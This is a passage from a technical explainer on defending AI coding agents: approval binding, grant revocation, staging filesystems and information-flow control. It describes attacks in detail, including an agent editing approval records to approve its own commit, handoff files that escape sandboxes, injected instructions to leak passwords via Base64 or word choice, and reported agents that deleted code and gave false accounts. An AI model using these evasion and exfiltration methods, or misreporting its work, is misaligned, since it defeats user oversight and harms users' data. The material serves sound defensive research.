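When the agent presents the approval, the broker resolves the request again, recalculates these facts and compares them with the stored ones. A change to any of them invalidates the approval. The broker then marks the approval as used, under a lock so that a reviewer's simultaneous update can't restore it. ZTAC also refuses forms of git commit that take files directly from the workspace, because those files could change after the review.

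When Commey removed the object and repository facts but still required an exact match on the request, the two attacks described above succeeded again. The approval records also need protection. With the broker running but no sandbox around the agent process, the agent edited the stored records and approved its own commit.

Some git operations are only partly covered. A merge or rebase can depend on a branch that isn't among the stored facts, so Commey doesn't claim that these commands act on the revision the reviewer saw. Ana also can't determine from the binding whether a commit is harmful.

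Frequent prompts may make her careless about that decision. ZTAC produced 8 prompts in 46 test operations, and Commey's simulated reviewer approved them all, so the tests don't show how attentive a person would be. The agent can read back a file without approval if it wrote the file through the broker and the contents haven't changed, which reduces the number of prompts. The broker recognises the contents by their hash, a short value calculated from the data.

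### When an approved command does more than its text suggests

Even when an approval is bound to an exact request and object, it doesn't limit the effects of programs that the request starts. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026), a working draft, studied this in Claude Code with 19 or 20 runs per scenario. In one scenario, the user approved an exact git commit command. The repository had a hook, a script that git runs automatically before a commit, that added every changed file. In 9 of 20 runs, the commit included a change that the user hadn't meant to include. The model had issued the approved command unchanged, and no attacker was present.

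Wang describes six ways in which an approved action and the executed one can differ:

- Scope: an approval for a pattern, such as any command that runs the tests, covers a script that reads an unrelated file.
- Argument: the exact command has an additional effect, as with the hook.
- Time: a later session uses the approval.
- Tool: a different program or tool runs under it.
- Delegation: a subagent uses an approval given to its parent.
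- Meaning: the description shown to the user leaves out part of what she is approving. GhostApproval's dialogs had a similar defect.

Whether some of these count as failures depends on what an approval covers. Wang assumes that it doesn't extend to subagents or later sessions unless the user's settings allow it, but acknowledges that Claude Code's interface doesn't establish this. The rates also come from specially constructed projects, so they don't measure how often the problem occurs in ordinary work.

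Wang then built an approval token, a cryptographic code calculated from the user, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry time. The token stopped every case of delegation, and it stopped reuse between sessions in the one arrangement tested. It had no effect on the scope failures and changed the outcome of only one of the 20 hook runs. In those cases, every field in the token matched, because the difference arose inside a program that the approved command had started.

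A harness can deal with these effects by limiting what the command can do when it runs. ZTAC disables git's hooks and runs git in a sandbox, so its reviewer doesn't have to predict what a hook would add. The sandbox matters even more when an approval covers a pattern of commands, because Ana agrees before any particular command exists.

### Revoking access with a forwarder

Suppose Ana has let the agent use /home/ana/tax for one calculation and now wants to withdraw that access. Changing the directory's permissions doesn't help, because the agent runs under her user ID and she would lock herself out as well. If the harness holds the only descriptor for the directory, it can withdraw access by closing that descriptor. But if it has passed a copy to another process, that copy keeps working after the harness closes its own, and Linux has no general system call for revoking a descriptor.

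The standard capability solution is a revocable forwarder, an object that passes requests on to the real one until somebody switches it off:

```
make_revocable(target):
    active = true

    forwarder(request):
        if not active: refuse
        return target(request)

    revoke():
        active = false

    return forwarder, revoke
```

The harness gives the agent the forwarder and keeps `revoke` for Ana. The agent can share the forwarder with a subagent, but both lose access when Ana revokes it. Separate forwarders for proj and tax let her revoke one and keep the other. Her editor uses neither forwarder, so revoking them doesn't affect it.

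On an ordinary operating system, a broker can act as the forwarder. It keeps the descriptor and gives the agent an identifier that is useless without the broker. The broker must itself perform every operation the agent requests through that identifier. If the agent asks to open tax/notes.txt and gets a raw descriptor, it can keep reading the file after Ana revokes the directory. The broker should instead return another revocable identifier for the file. Capability designers call this arrangement a membrane, because everything obtained through the first forwarder gets its own forwarder.

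Access is harder to revoke from a program running in a command sandbox. The program opens files directly under rules fixed at launch, so withdrawing a directory generally means stopping the program and every process it has started.

### Ending a grant when its purpose ends

Ana may forget to revoke access. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a system called PORTICO that withdraws temporary access when the part of the task that needed it is complete. Before the session, somebody writes a contract listing the files available at the start, those the agent may request later, the events that end each grant, and the actions that are always forbidden. PORTICO sits between the model and its tools and enforces the contract.

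In the paper's main example, an agent adds a timeout setting to one source file and then has to carry the change into another:

| Event | PORTICO's response |
|---|---|
| The task starts | Makes the first source file, its test and the test command available |
| The agent tries to read the packaging notes | Refuses, because the contract never allows them |
| The agent requests the second source file | Issues handles for it, usable from the next step |
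| The agent edits the second file | Permits the edit |
| The tests pass | Revokes the handles |
| The agent uses an old handle | Refuses |

The handles, much like those of a forwarder, are identifiers that PORTICO looks up in its own records. Each belongs to one grant and allows particular operations on particular resources. Only trusted events, such as a test result from a process that PORTICO started or a decision by the user, can end or renew a grant. The model can't extend its access by writing that it is still working on the file.

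Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same times but never revoked them. Both completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent later tried to read the temporary file again, PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the version without revocation allowed all ten. PORTICO also blocked all six scripted attempts to write through an old handle, while the other version allowed them all. The results were the same in six further cases with a live model, which covered file writes, git changes and network access.

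These totals follow almost directly from the designs, since a system without revocation will accept an old handle. They show that PORTICO's revocation works as specified, but not how often an agent would misuse leftover access. The comparison also doesn't establish that expired options need to be hidden from the model. A version that kept a broad range of options visible but rejected expired handles at execution prevented the same forbidden actions. It produced more blocked requests than PORTICO in one set of tests (84 against 67) and fewer in another (39 against 48).

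Revoking access early leaves some tasks unfinished. In a set of tasks that needed temporary access, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 under a fixed allowlist. In a smaller test on real repositories, it completed 31 of 42, while the version without revocation completed all 42. Some contracts ended a grant too soon or provided no trusted way to renew it, and sometimes the model didn't request a new one. Ana would notice the unfinished work and could fix it by granting access again, but she might never notice a grant that had stayed open.

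A grant can also end after PORTICO has permitted a write but before the write takes effect, which makes the permission check out of date. PORTICO avoided this in the tests by handling one request at a time. A system that handles several at once has to either check the handle again immediately before each effect, or delay the revocation until the operation has finished and only then report it to Ana. Even when timed correctly, revocation applies only to future operations. Whatever the model has already read stays in its context, and any copy the agent made in proj remains there.

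## Harmful changes inside the permitted directory

Suppose Ana's harness applies every technique described so far. Its file tools act only inside proj, a kernel sandbox confines the programs they start, and each grant ends on time. The agent can still delete her notes, because she gave it write access to them. It can also write a file that one of her own programs will later run. Neither harm violates the containment property, which limits where a tool acts but not what it does there.

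### Data for the file tool, instructions for another program

A handoff is a file written inside the workspace that a program outside the sandbox later executes or obeys. The file tool treats it as ordinary data. Development tools look for many such files, and some act on them without asking:

| File in the workspace | What acts on it | When |
|---|---|---|
| .vscode/tasks.json | The editor | When Ana opens the folder |
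| Hooks in an agent's project settings | The agent's harness | At set events, such as when she submits a prompt |
| Settings of a nested git repository | Git | When a git command runs there |
| Interpreter in a virtual environment, a directory with a project's own copy of Python | The editor | When it finds the environment |
| Makefile | The build tool make | When she next builds the project |
| Rust procedural macro, code that runs during compilation | The editor's language server | While it analyses the project |

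Some shell prompts run git every time they appear, as Zed warns, so Ana could trigger a handoff without typing a git command.

A directory's name doesn't reliably show whether the files in it are dangerous. Commey points out that git accepts a directory of any name as a repository if it contains a HEAD file and directories called objects and refs. A rule that protects only .git would therefore miss a repository called docs/samples. Editors also recognise a virtual environment by its contents.

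In July 2026, the security company Pillar Security described handoffs that escaped the sandboxes of four widely used products, Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. The agent stayed within its sandbox and wrote a file that a trusted program outside later ran. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, three vendors released patches, while Google downgraded the two findings about its products.

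### Why no path guarantee excludes handoffs

The file tool lets the agent write .vscode/tasks.json, and the containment property doesn't cover the editor that later runs a task from that file. In Miller's terms, the agent has permission only to write in proj, but its authority includes whatever the editor will do with the file.

A stricter path check wouldn't help, because the path was correct and led the tool to the right file. To stop a handoff, a designer has to prevent the write, confine the program that would act on the file, or have someone inspect the file before that program runs. Path rules can prevent the write only if their author knows that some program treats the file as instructions.

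### ZTAC's handoff tests

Commey tried eight handoffs against ZTAC and a command sandbox modelled on those in deployed products. The sandbox let programs write only in the workspace and a temporary directory, and gave them no network access. All eight handoffs succeeded against the sandbox. ZTAC held five for review and blocked the other three.

In ZTAC, whether a write was held or blocked depended on how the agent made it. The five held attempts were direct requests to the broker, which can wait for a reviewer. They involved a repository's HEAD file, an agent hook and several ways of reaching an editor task. The three blocked attempts came from programs the broker had started, which run in a sandbox that refuses anything the broker would hold. The five held attempts succeeded when Commey removed the approval requirement, and the three blocked attempts succeeded when he removed the path rules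 from the program sandbox.

To test the repository and interpreter attacks, the test software ran git status in the planted repository, or ran the planted interpreter, outside any sandbox, as a developer would. It then checked whether the payload had created a marker file outside the workspace. Editor tasks and agent hooks need an interactive editor, so for those the software checked only whether the file contained the payload, not whether an editor would run it.

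Holding a request for review doesn't by itself prevent the change, because the outcome depends on the reviewer. In these tests, nobody answered the requests. The reviewer sees the resolved path, so if a symlink makes `.vscode` available as `editor`, a write to `editor/tasks.json` appears as a write to `.vscode/tasks.json`.

The command sandbox had the same weakness in Commey's replays of ten disclosed incidents. It stopped the four in which a program had to act outside the workspace but failed in the other six, where the payload was a file in the workspace or a write through a symlink.

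ZTAC's default policy has 26 path rules, several of which cover likely handoffs. Agents need approval to write shell scripts, automated build workflows under .github, or files in the settings directories of common editors and agents. The rules also protect the files that git or an editor uses to recognise a git repository or virtual environment, whatever the directory's name. This protection and ZTAC's ban on creating processes together make the ordinary task of setting up a virtual environment fail.

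Commey acknowledges that the rules cover only the consumers he knows about. If another tool executes a different file, ZTAC won't protect it until somebody adds a rule. Rules can't settle the case of a Makefile or a test, because editing such files is often the agent's job. The change runs when the developer next builds the project, and only a review can show whether it is harmful.

Ana has to do that review before she builds as well as before she commits. An ordinary git diff is not enough because it omits ignored files, which usually include the virtual environment. Git itself can also act on a planted file. It is safer to run git and the first build in the sandbox, and to read the changes there before using any other tool on them.

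### Protecting configuration files

NVIDIA considers it mandatory to prevent an agent from modifying its own configuration or extensions, wherever they are, and says the product shouldn't let the user approve such a change. If Ana wants to change a hook, she has to edit the file herself.

Hooks and the commands that start local MCP servers often run outside the sandbox, so a change to either can let code escape it. Project settings may also contain the list of commands that the agent can run without asking. Instruction files such as CLAUDE.md are plain text, but the agent reads them in later sessions, so an attacker who changes one can keep influencing the agent. If Ana commits a malicious hook, it also reaches everyone who clones the repository.

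Products protect fewer files than this, and they differ in whether the user can make an exception:

| Source | Files protected inside the workspace | Can the user allow an agent to change them? |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's guidance | All agent configuration and extensions | No |
| Zed's sandbox | Git metadata | Not while the command is sandboxed |
| Codex's default sandbox | .git, .agents and .codex | Only by running outside the sandbox |
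| Claude Code | .git, .claude, .vscode, .idea and .husky, among others | Yes |
| ZTAC | Git metadata, editor and agent settings, and other known handoffs | Yes, except for direct writes to .git |

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex makes .git read-only whether it is a directory or a file that points to a repository elsewhere, and in the second case it makes the other location read-only too. It also makes the .agents and .codex directories read-only if they exist. This wording doesn't guarantee protection for a .codex directory that the agent creates, so Ana could create both directories before the session. She can also write a stricter profile. An example in OpenAI's *Permissions* makes .devcontainer, which holds settings for development containers, read-only and denies access to .env files.

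According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code doesn't automatically approve writes to its protected paths except in a mode that bypasses permissions and in planning sessions where that mode is available. Anthropic recommends the bypass mode only for isolated environments such as containers. A project's settings file can't turn the mode on, so an agent that changed this file couldn't use it to switch off permission prompts in the next session.

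Zed restricts git most strictly, so a sandboxed command can't stage or commit changes, which both write to git's metadata. The agent can still create a submodule (a repository nested inside the project) and control its metadata. Zed lists this among the remaining risks and suggests turning off language servers that run code from the project and choosing a shell prompt that doesn't execute programs named in a repository's settings. These measures restrict the programs that read project files, so they work even for files missing from the list of protected paths.

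### Overwriting, deleting and hidden effects

An agent can also do serious damage without any other program's help. Of the 207 reports of confirmed harm or demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues collected, 44% involved writes (such as replacing source code with placeholders), 39% involved deletions, and 17% involved leaks of secrets. One agent was asked to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all of the project's code. Another deleted 90% of a project after the user turned off delete protection so that it could clean up duplicates.

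Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports that mention when they noticed it. In the reports that describe the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as though nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%, for example by inventing test results. In 40% of the reports with a known outcome, the user could not recover some or all of the data.

Permission prompts often fail to prevent harmful changes, because an approved command can do more than its text suggests. Suppose Ana approves "make package", and the Makefile calls a script that deletes the source directory after copying it. The agent may not notice either, because it sees only the command's output, which may not mention the deletion.

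Git can restore only the file versions that Ana has committed or staged. It doesn't track ignored files or anything outside the repository, and an agent with write access to .git can delete the history. Saving a copy of the whole project after every command would avoid these gaps but would be slow in a large project.

### How YoloFS stages changes

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. It sits on top of the user's existing filesystem, called the base. The agent's commands run with YoloFS as their root directory, so every path they open passes through it. As with Sandlock's redirected writes, the commands read the original files combined with their own changes. Ana's editor still uses the base, so it doesn't show the changes until she commits them, which here means applying them to the base rather than making a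 git commit.

YoloFS keeps three things:

- A file store holds the contents of new and changed files.
- An override tree, kept in memory, records where the contents of each changed path now come from.
- A journal lists the changes in order.

Suppose the agent overwrites the notes, deletes the Makefile and renames the drafts directory:

| Agent's operation | Entry in the override tree | Effect on the base |
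|---|---|---|
| Overwrite docs/notes.txt | docs/notes.txt: stored file 1 | none |
| Delete Makefile | Makefile: absent | none |
| Rename drafts to plans | plans: the base directory drafts; drafts: absent | none |

When the agent opens an existing file for writing, YoloFS copies it into the store, and later writes go to the copy. Renaming a file copies nothing, because the new path can refer to the old location in the base. OverlayFS, a Linux filesystem that some agent sandboxes use for staging, stores changes in a directory with the same layout as the original, so it has to copy a file from the base before renaming it. This is slow for large files.

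At the end of the session, a separate program reads the journal and shows Ana the net changes. She can commit them, discard them or leave them for later. The agent cannot commit or discard them. If she commits them, the program moves the stored files into place and carries out the deletions and renames. If she discards them, it clears the store and the journal, and her files stay as they were.

Staging also delays handoffs. A planted editor task can't affect Ana's editor while it is only in the file store, and it appears in the review even if git would ignore it. Once she commits the changes, the task is an ordinary file in proj and her editor may run it. She should avoid editing files that the agent is working on, because the commit step writes the agent's version to the same path and could replace her newer one.

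### Snapshots and travelling back

With staging alone, Ana would have to accept or discard a long list of changes from many commands. YoloFS therefore takes a snapshot after each command by default and gives the agent a summary of the files it changed. If the agent sees something wrong, it can return to an earlier snapshot, which Zhong and colleagues call travel:

```
A    the agent edits docs/notes.txt
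     snapshot 1
B    a clean-up script deletes docs
     snapshot 2
     the agent travels to snapshot 1
C    the agent deletes one temporary file
```

The workspace now contains the changes from A and C. The journal still contains B, so Ana can see what the script did, and the agent can return to snapshot 2 if travelling back was a mistake.

A snapshot consists only of a marker in the journal and a new generation number. If the agent later writes to a stored file from an earlier generation, YoloFS makes a new copy and keeps the old one. To move to a snapshot, the program replays the journal entries that led to it, skips the abandoned ones, and gives the kernel the resulting override tree. Each entry also records where the path's contents came from before the change, so the program can summarise one command without replaying the whole session.

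Because the kernel uses only the current override tree, ordinary file operations don't slow down as snapshots accumulate. OverlayFS needs another layer for each snapshot, and in the tests it failed at about 50. In a workload based on a real series of Linux kernel patches, YoloFS ran about as fast as the ordinary filesystem, apart from an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

### Asking about a file when a program opens it

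Undoing a change doesn't help if the agent has read a secret, so YoloFS also controls access before it happens. Each path can have one of five policies:

- *allow* permits reading, writing and running files.
- *write-ask* permits reading and running but asks the user before a write.
- *read-only* permits reading and running but refuses writes.
- *ask* asks the user about any access.
- *deny* refuses every access.

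A path without its own policy inherits the policy of the nearest parent directory that has one. Ana could set proj to *allow*, proj/.env to *deny* and the rest of her home directory to *ask*. If a build script then tries to open /home/ana/.secrets, YoloFS pauses it and shows her the path, the operation and the name of the process. She can answer once or create a rule for later accesses. If she doesn't respond in time, YoloFS denies access. The agent can't change the rules or answer for her.

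Zhong and colleagues call this progressive permission, because Ana refines the policy during the session instead of predicting every file a task will need. Unlike ZTAC, YoloFS can also prompt for permission when a running script opens a file. However, it attaches its rules to paths, so a rule on .env may not cover the hard link docs/settings.txt.

### Results with hidden side effects and routine tasks

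To test the snapshots, Zhong and colleagues created 11 small projects in which a routine command did unexpected damage. For example, a code formatter deleted documentation, and a packaging command deleted the source. In some projects the damaging code was visible in a short script, and in others it was hidden behind several scripts or in a compiled program. They ran Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, both with and without YoloFS, and didn't tell it to look for destructive changes.

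Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in 10 of the 11 projects and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and restored an earlier state in 8 projects. It accepted the changes in the remaining 3, but they were only staged, so the user could reject them. YoloFS kept the damage from reaching the original files in all 11.

In the three cases Claude missed, the changes looked like part of the task. A deployment script copied the source to a staging directory and then deleted the original. Claude noted the deletion but considered it normal. An installation script replaced the project's settings with production defaults. A person could make the same mistake, particularly when reading a long list of changes. These projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a summary of a large build would be much harder to check.

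The test also involved an honest agent and a destructive script. Self-correction is a defence against accidents, but a model steered by a prompt injection can't be expected to undo the damage, which leaves Ana's review as the only remaining check.

A second test covered 112 routine operations, such as copying a file or searching a directory. A simulated user approved every request:

| System | Successful tasks | User interactions per task |
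|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS needed fewer interactions than Claude Code alone because commands could change files in the project without a prompt. The count includes only the decisions an agent needed to continue, so it excludes the final review, where YoloFS moves much of the user's work. The agents also had instructions to use shell commands in this test, so a developer who adopts YoloFS should make sure that the harness's built-in file tools also go through it.

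### Deciding on a call by its effects

After a command has run, YoloFS shows what it did to the files. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) propose finding out, before an agent calls a tool, what that tool could do. Their design is for third-party tools, whose descriptions may be incomplete. In their example, the description of a write_file tool mentions only writing a file, but the tool also sends usage statistics over the network, which a model can't detect by reading the description.

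The design combines an analysis of the tool's code with checks when it runs:

1. The tool's developer puts a small wrapper around each operation that has an outside effect, such as writing a file. The wrapper accepts a policy for the current call.
2. An analyser examines the code without running it and lists the kinds of effect it can have. This list is called a synopsis. The analyser also checks that the code uses the wrappers and passes the policy to them unchanged.
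3. The tool server sends the synopsis to the user's client program.
4. Before each call, the client compares the synopsis with the user's policy. It either rejects the call or sends it with a policy for the wrappers.
5. During the call, each wrapper checks the actual path or network address and refuses anything the policy forbids.

The first comparison alone catches the undisclosed statistics. If Ana is working on private code and her policy forbids network use, the client rejects the tool. The analysis alone can't determine whether a write is acceptable, because the path isn't known until the call. Without the wrappers, the client would have to either reject every tool that writes files or let those tools write anywhere.

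Adam and colleagues tested a prototype in three scenarios, each with a version the user intended and a harmful one. They recorded the model's messages once and replayed them under each form of protection:

| Protection | Intended versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around the tool server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
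| Code analysis with wrappers | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In one scenario, the agent copied a .env file into a project and later published the project on GitHub. This was harmless if the file contained only a debugging option, but harmful if it contained an API key. The fixed sandbox allowed both versions. The combined design could hide .env from the git command or block git's network access when the key was present.

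The six replayed sessions demonstrate the prototype but don't measure its reliability. The test also assumed that something else would supply a suitable policy for each request, so it didn't cover the hard problem of working out what the user wants. The prototype analyses only tools written in Rust. Many tool servers use Python or JavaScript, where the analysis would be less certain and would probably reject more harmless calls. A full version would need remote attestation, a way to prove that a server is running the code that the analyser examined.

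Knowing the kind of effect doesn't help much with handoffs, because writing docs/notes.txt and writing .vscode/tasks.json are both file writes inside the workspace. The policy can treat them differently only if somebody lists the second path, so it has the same enumeration problem as ZTAC.

If a call late in a series violates the policy, the effects of the earlier calls remain. Adam and colleagues suggest treating all the calls from one prompt as a transaction, so that either every change takes effect or none does, but they leave this to future work.

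### What staging can undo

YoloFS already provides something close to a transaction for files, but an agent's work often has effects that files don't record:

| Effect | Does discarding the staged changes undo it? |
|---|---|
| The agent overwrites, deletes or renames a file | Yes, until Ana commits the changes |
| The agent plants an editor task or hook | Yes, if Ana notices it before committing |
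| The agent reads a secret | No, the text stays in the model's context |
| A program sends data to another computer | No |
| A program changes a remote database or sends an email | No |

Restoring a snapshot undoes only local changes, which can cause a new problem. Suppose a script changes the structure of a remote database and records the change in a local file. If the agent restores the previous snapshot, the record disappears but the database keeps its new structure. The agent may then run the script again and damage the data. A harness should therefore ask for approval before calls that change remote systems, and tell the agent which effects a snapshot doesn't cover.

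Staging also stops protecting files once Ana has committed them. If she discovers a week later that a script shortened one of her data files, she needs a backup stored somewhere the agent can't write.

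## Data leaving through permitted channels

The containment property limits which files a tool may open. Once a tool returns a file's contents, they are text in the model's context, where path rules don't apply. Where the contents go next depends on what else the agent is allowed to do, especially over the network.

### One secret and one allowed address

Suppose Ana lets her agent read proj/.env, because it needs a database password to run the tests. She also lets it post bug reports to tracker.example, a public site. A sentence planted in a README tells the agent to include the password in its next report, in encoded form:

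| Step | What the harness checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read .env | Is the file in the workspace, and did Ana approve the read? | yes |
| Encode the password | Nothing, because the model does this while writing its output | – |
| Post the report | Is the address on the list? | yes |
| Post the report | Does the text contain anything that looks like a key? | no |

Ana deliberately granted both permissions, which are harmful only in combination. Zhao and colleagues call this a capability-composition attack, because the attacker doesn't break the rules of any single interface.

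Only 2 of 74 attacks succeeded against ZTAC, and both worked this way. One encoded an access key in Base64, a standard way of writing data as ordinary characters, and the other sent each half of the key in a separate request.

Commey's ZTAC broker allows requests only to specific ports on specific hosts, so a permitted host's other services stay out of reach, and it checks every redirect against the same rules. It also searches the address, headers and body of each request for private keys and the token formats of common services. The search catches a key that the agent sends unchanged, including one it pastes into a report by accident.

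Searching for patterns can't reliably stop a deliberate leak, partly because many passwords have no recognisable format. The broker could instead search for the exact contents of .env, decode Base64 and keep track of earlier requests, but the attacker can choose another encoding. If the agent encrypts the password first, the scanner has only random-looking characters to check. The agent can also hide a secret in ordinary text. A random key of 20 characters, each with 64 possible values, contains 120 bits of information, so the agent can convey it by choosing between two synonyms at 120 places in its reports. A scanner would have no basis for blocking either word.

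The list of addresses has another weakness. An attacker may have an account on an allowed site, and if the agent supplies the attacker's login, it can post to that account. Commey recommends that the broker attach the key for the model's API, so that the key never enters the agent's process. If the broker also attached Ana's login for the tracker and removed any login the agent supplied, the agent could post there only as Ana, and it wouldn't need to read her login from a file.

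### Boebert's argument and the reply

There is an older dispute about whether capability systems can stop secrets from moving to a place where more people can read them. In 1984, W. E. Boebert argued that an "unmodified capability machine" could not. He considered a system with secret and public data and two rules:

- A program may read only data at or below its own level.
- A program may write only data at or above its own level. This rule is called the *-property, or star property.

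In Boebert's machine, capabilities are the only control on access to storage. Each one combines a reference to a segment of memory with a mode, such as read or write. A trusted component gives every program the capabilities that the two rules allow. As Miller and colleagues retell it, the attack then takes three steps:

1. A public program holds a capability for writing to the public segment. It stores a copy of that capability in the segment.
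2. A secret program, which may read public data, fetches the copy.
3. The secret program reads the secret segment and uses the fetched capability to write what it found into the public one.

Miller and colleagues agree that this design fails, but they trace the failure to an assumption that programs can send capabilities anywhere they can send data. In most capability systems, including KeyKOS and EROS, the kernel keeps data and capabilities separate. The trusted component can then issue separate permissions for reading data and for fetching capabilities, and never issue permission to fetch capabilities across levels. The secret program would get only data at step 2. Miller and colleagues also cite a formal proof from 2000 that any capability system with independent controls on data transfer and capability transfer can enforce the *-property.

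They concede that Boebert's result holds for systems that can't distinguish capabilities from data. In a password capability system such as Amoeba, for example, a capability is a string of bits that works for anyone who knows it. Some designers of such systems have found ways around the problem.

In a 2015 mailing-list exchange, Jerry Leichter complained that the paper "cheats a bit" by answering objections with extensions to the capability model. The complaint is partly fair, because Boebert was writing about an unmodified machine. But Miller and colleagues argue that their version still satisfies his definition, and Miller and Shapiro maintain that the original 1966 design can enforce the *-property without additions.

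### Which premise fits a broker

File descriptors fit the premise of the reply because the kernel treats sending data and sending a descriptor as different operations. Copying a descriptor's number doesn't pass on the descriptor, which a process has to send through a Unix socket in a special kind of message. If the broker keeps every descriptor and returns only file contents, the agent has no descriptors to pass on.

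The identifiers that a broker issues in place of descriptors may fit Boebert's premise instead. If the broker accepts an identifier from whoever presents it, one agent can write the identifier into a shared file and another can read and use it, as in Boebert's attack. To prevent this, the broker has to tie each identifier to the agent that received it.

Signed requests, like those in ZTAC, do this only while each agent keeps its signing key private. A compromised agent can read its own key and could give it to another agent. Giving each agent a socket that no other process can open would be safer.

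Even with this fixed, Ana's password can still leak, because her agent can already read a secret and write to a public site without obtaining another capability. In Boebert's terms, Ana has given a secret-level program permission to write public data, which the *-property forbids. She can either stop giving both permissions to one process or track what the process does with the data.

### Keeping secrets and exits apart

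With separation, no process holds both sensitive data and a way to send it out. Commey relates this to what the developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content and a means of communicating with the outside. An attack needs all three. A coding agent can hardly avoid untrusted content, since other people write much of what is in a repository, so the practical choice is between the data and the exit. Ana could divide the work between two agents:

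```
inside agent      reads proj and .env, runs the tests
                  no network access except to its model

outside agent     reads web pages, posts to the tracker
                  no access to proj
```

The outside agent can save documentation in a folder that the inside agent may read but not change. The documentation may contain a planted instruction that causes damage in proj, but the inside agent has nowhere to send the password. Nothing may pass from the inside agent to the outside agent without a check. The two agents therefore can't share a writable folder, a temporary directory or notes from earlier sessions, and the outside agent must not push commits that the inside agent made.

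When the inside agent finds a bug, Ana has to read its report and post it herself. She will notice a password in plain text, but not one hidden in the choice of words. A fixed form is safer than free text because it holds less information, but a form with a pass-or-fail box for each of 120 tests can still hold the whole 120-bit key.

Data can also leave through the connection to the model. Unless Ana runs the model on her own machine, she has to accept that its provider can see the contents of .env. The broker should then supply the API key, so that the agent can't use somebody else's account with that provider.

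ZTAC supports only part of this arrangement. The operator can give each agent different tools, but the list of allowed addresses applies to the whole broker, and agents reach their models through the same tool that posts to other sites. So an inside agent could also post to the tracker. Commey suggests using separate broker configurations to give each agent its own list.

Separating secrets from network access works badly for tasks that need both, such as deploying a program to a password-protected server. If the broker can attach the password, the agent doesn't have to see it. Otherwise, the harness needs a finer rule than keeping secrets from any agent that can send data out.

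### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow tracking attaches a label to each piece of data and carries it along to everything derived from that data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply the idea to agents in a system called FIDES. One kind of label lists the people who may read the data. When a program combines two pieces, only people on both lists may read the result:

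```
.env                      readers {Ana}
docs/notes.txt            readers {Ana, Ben}
a summary of both         readers {Ana} ∩ {Ana, Ben} = {Ana}

send notes.txt to Ben     allowed
send the summary to Ben   refused, because Ben may not read .env
```

Before each tool call that sends data out, the harness checks that everyone who can read the destination may also read the data. The check uses the data's label, not its text. Encoding the password from .env in Base64 makes no difference because the encoded version keeps the label of .env.

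A second kind of label records whether the data came from a trusted source. FIDES can refuse a consequential action, such as a payment, if untrusted data may have influenced it. This rule stops a planted instruction from triggering the action. The rule about readers limits what the attacker can learn, but it doesn't stop the model from obeying the instruction.

Language models make this kind of tracking difficult because the harness can't determine which parts of the context influenced an answer, so the safe assumption is that all of them did. Once the model has read .env, each later message gets the label {Ana}, and the agent can't post even "The tests pass" to the tracker. Costa and colleagues mention research on finding the messages that influenced an answer and regenerating it from those alone, which can justify a less restrictive label.

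FIDES mostly avoids the problem by keeping labelled data out of the context. If a tool result would make the context's label more restrictive, the harness stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without seeing what it contains. For questions about the contents, it can call a second, isolated model that has no tools and whose answer the harness can restrict to a fixed format. Ana's session might then go like this:

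```
read_file(".env")                   stored as v1, readers {Ana}
run_tests(password = v1)            stored as v2, readers {Ana}
ask_isolated("Did all pass?", v2)   stored as v3, yes or no only
inspect(v3)                         the main model sees "yes"
post(tracker, "All tests pass")     allowed if the policy accepts
                                    a yes-or-no answer
post(tracker, v1)                   refused
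```

The policy can make an exception for v3 because a yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit about the password. It should also limit the number of such answers, since 120 of them would be enough to reveal the whole key.

The design assumes that the harness is intact and that every tool labels its results correctly. If a tool assigns labels by file name, the hard link docs/settings.txt will give the agent the passwords without the label. Shell tools are even harder to label. FIDES labels a tool's result according to everything the tool might have read, so if a shell command can reach .env, all of the command's output and every file it writes get the label {Ana}. Ana can avoid this by blocking access to .env in the command sandbox.

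### What the tracking costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings. Without policy checks, an ordinary agent fell for 152 prompt injections and FIDES for 21. With the checks, neither fell for any. The table shows the percentage of tasks each design completed with GPT-4o under no attack. The last column is a plain average of the other four.

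| Design | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75 | 70 | 99 | 93 | 84 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37 | 73 | 38 | 20 | 42 |
| Variables only, with checks | 48 | 44 | 56 | 35 | 46 |
| FIDES with checks | 59 | 41 | 53 | 48 | 50 |

FIDES recovered only about 8 of the 42 points that the ordinary agent lost to the checks. Part of the remaining loss came from the model, which confused variable names or made unnecessary calls that lowered the trust label. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew to 16 points. Both models are old, so a current one would probably lose less.

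A better model can't complete the tasks that the policy is meant to block. Many of the banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file made the context untrusted, so the harness refused the payment. Coding agents also routinely act on text that somebody else wrote, such as when they read an issue and change the code to fix it. Ana might therefore enforce only the rule about readers, which protects her passwords without requiring her to trust every file in the repository.

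In these tests, FIDES created variables only for untrusted data, not for confidential data, and it didn't use restricted answer formats. The percentages therefore don't measure how many coding tasks an agent could finish with .env hidden in a variable.

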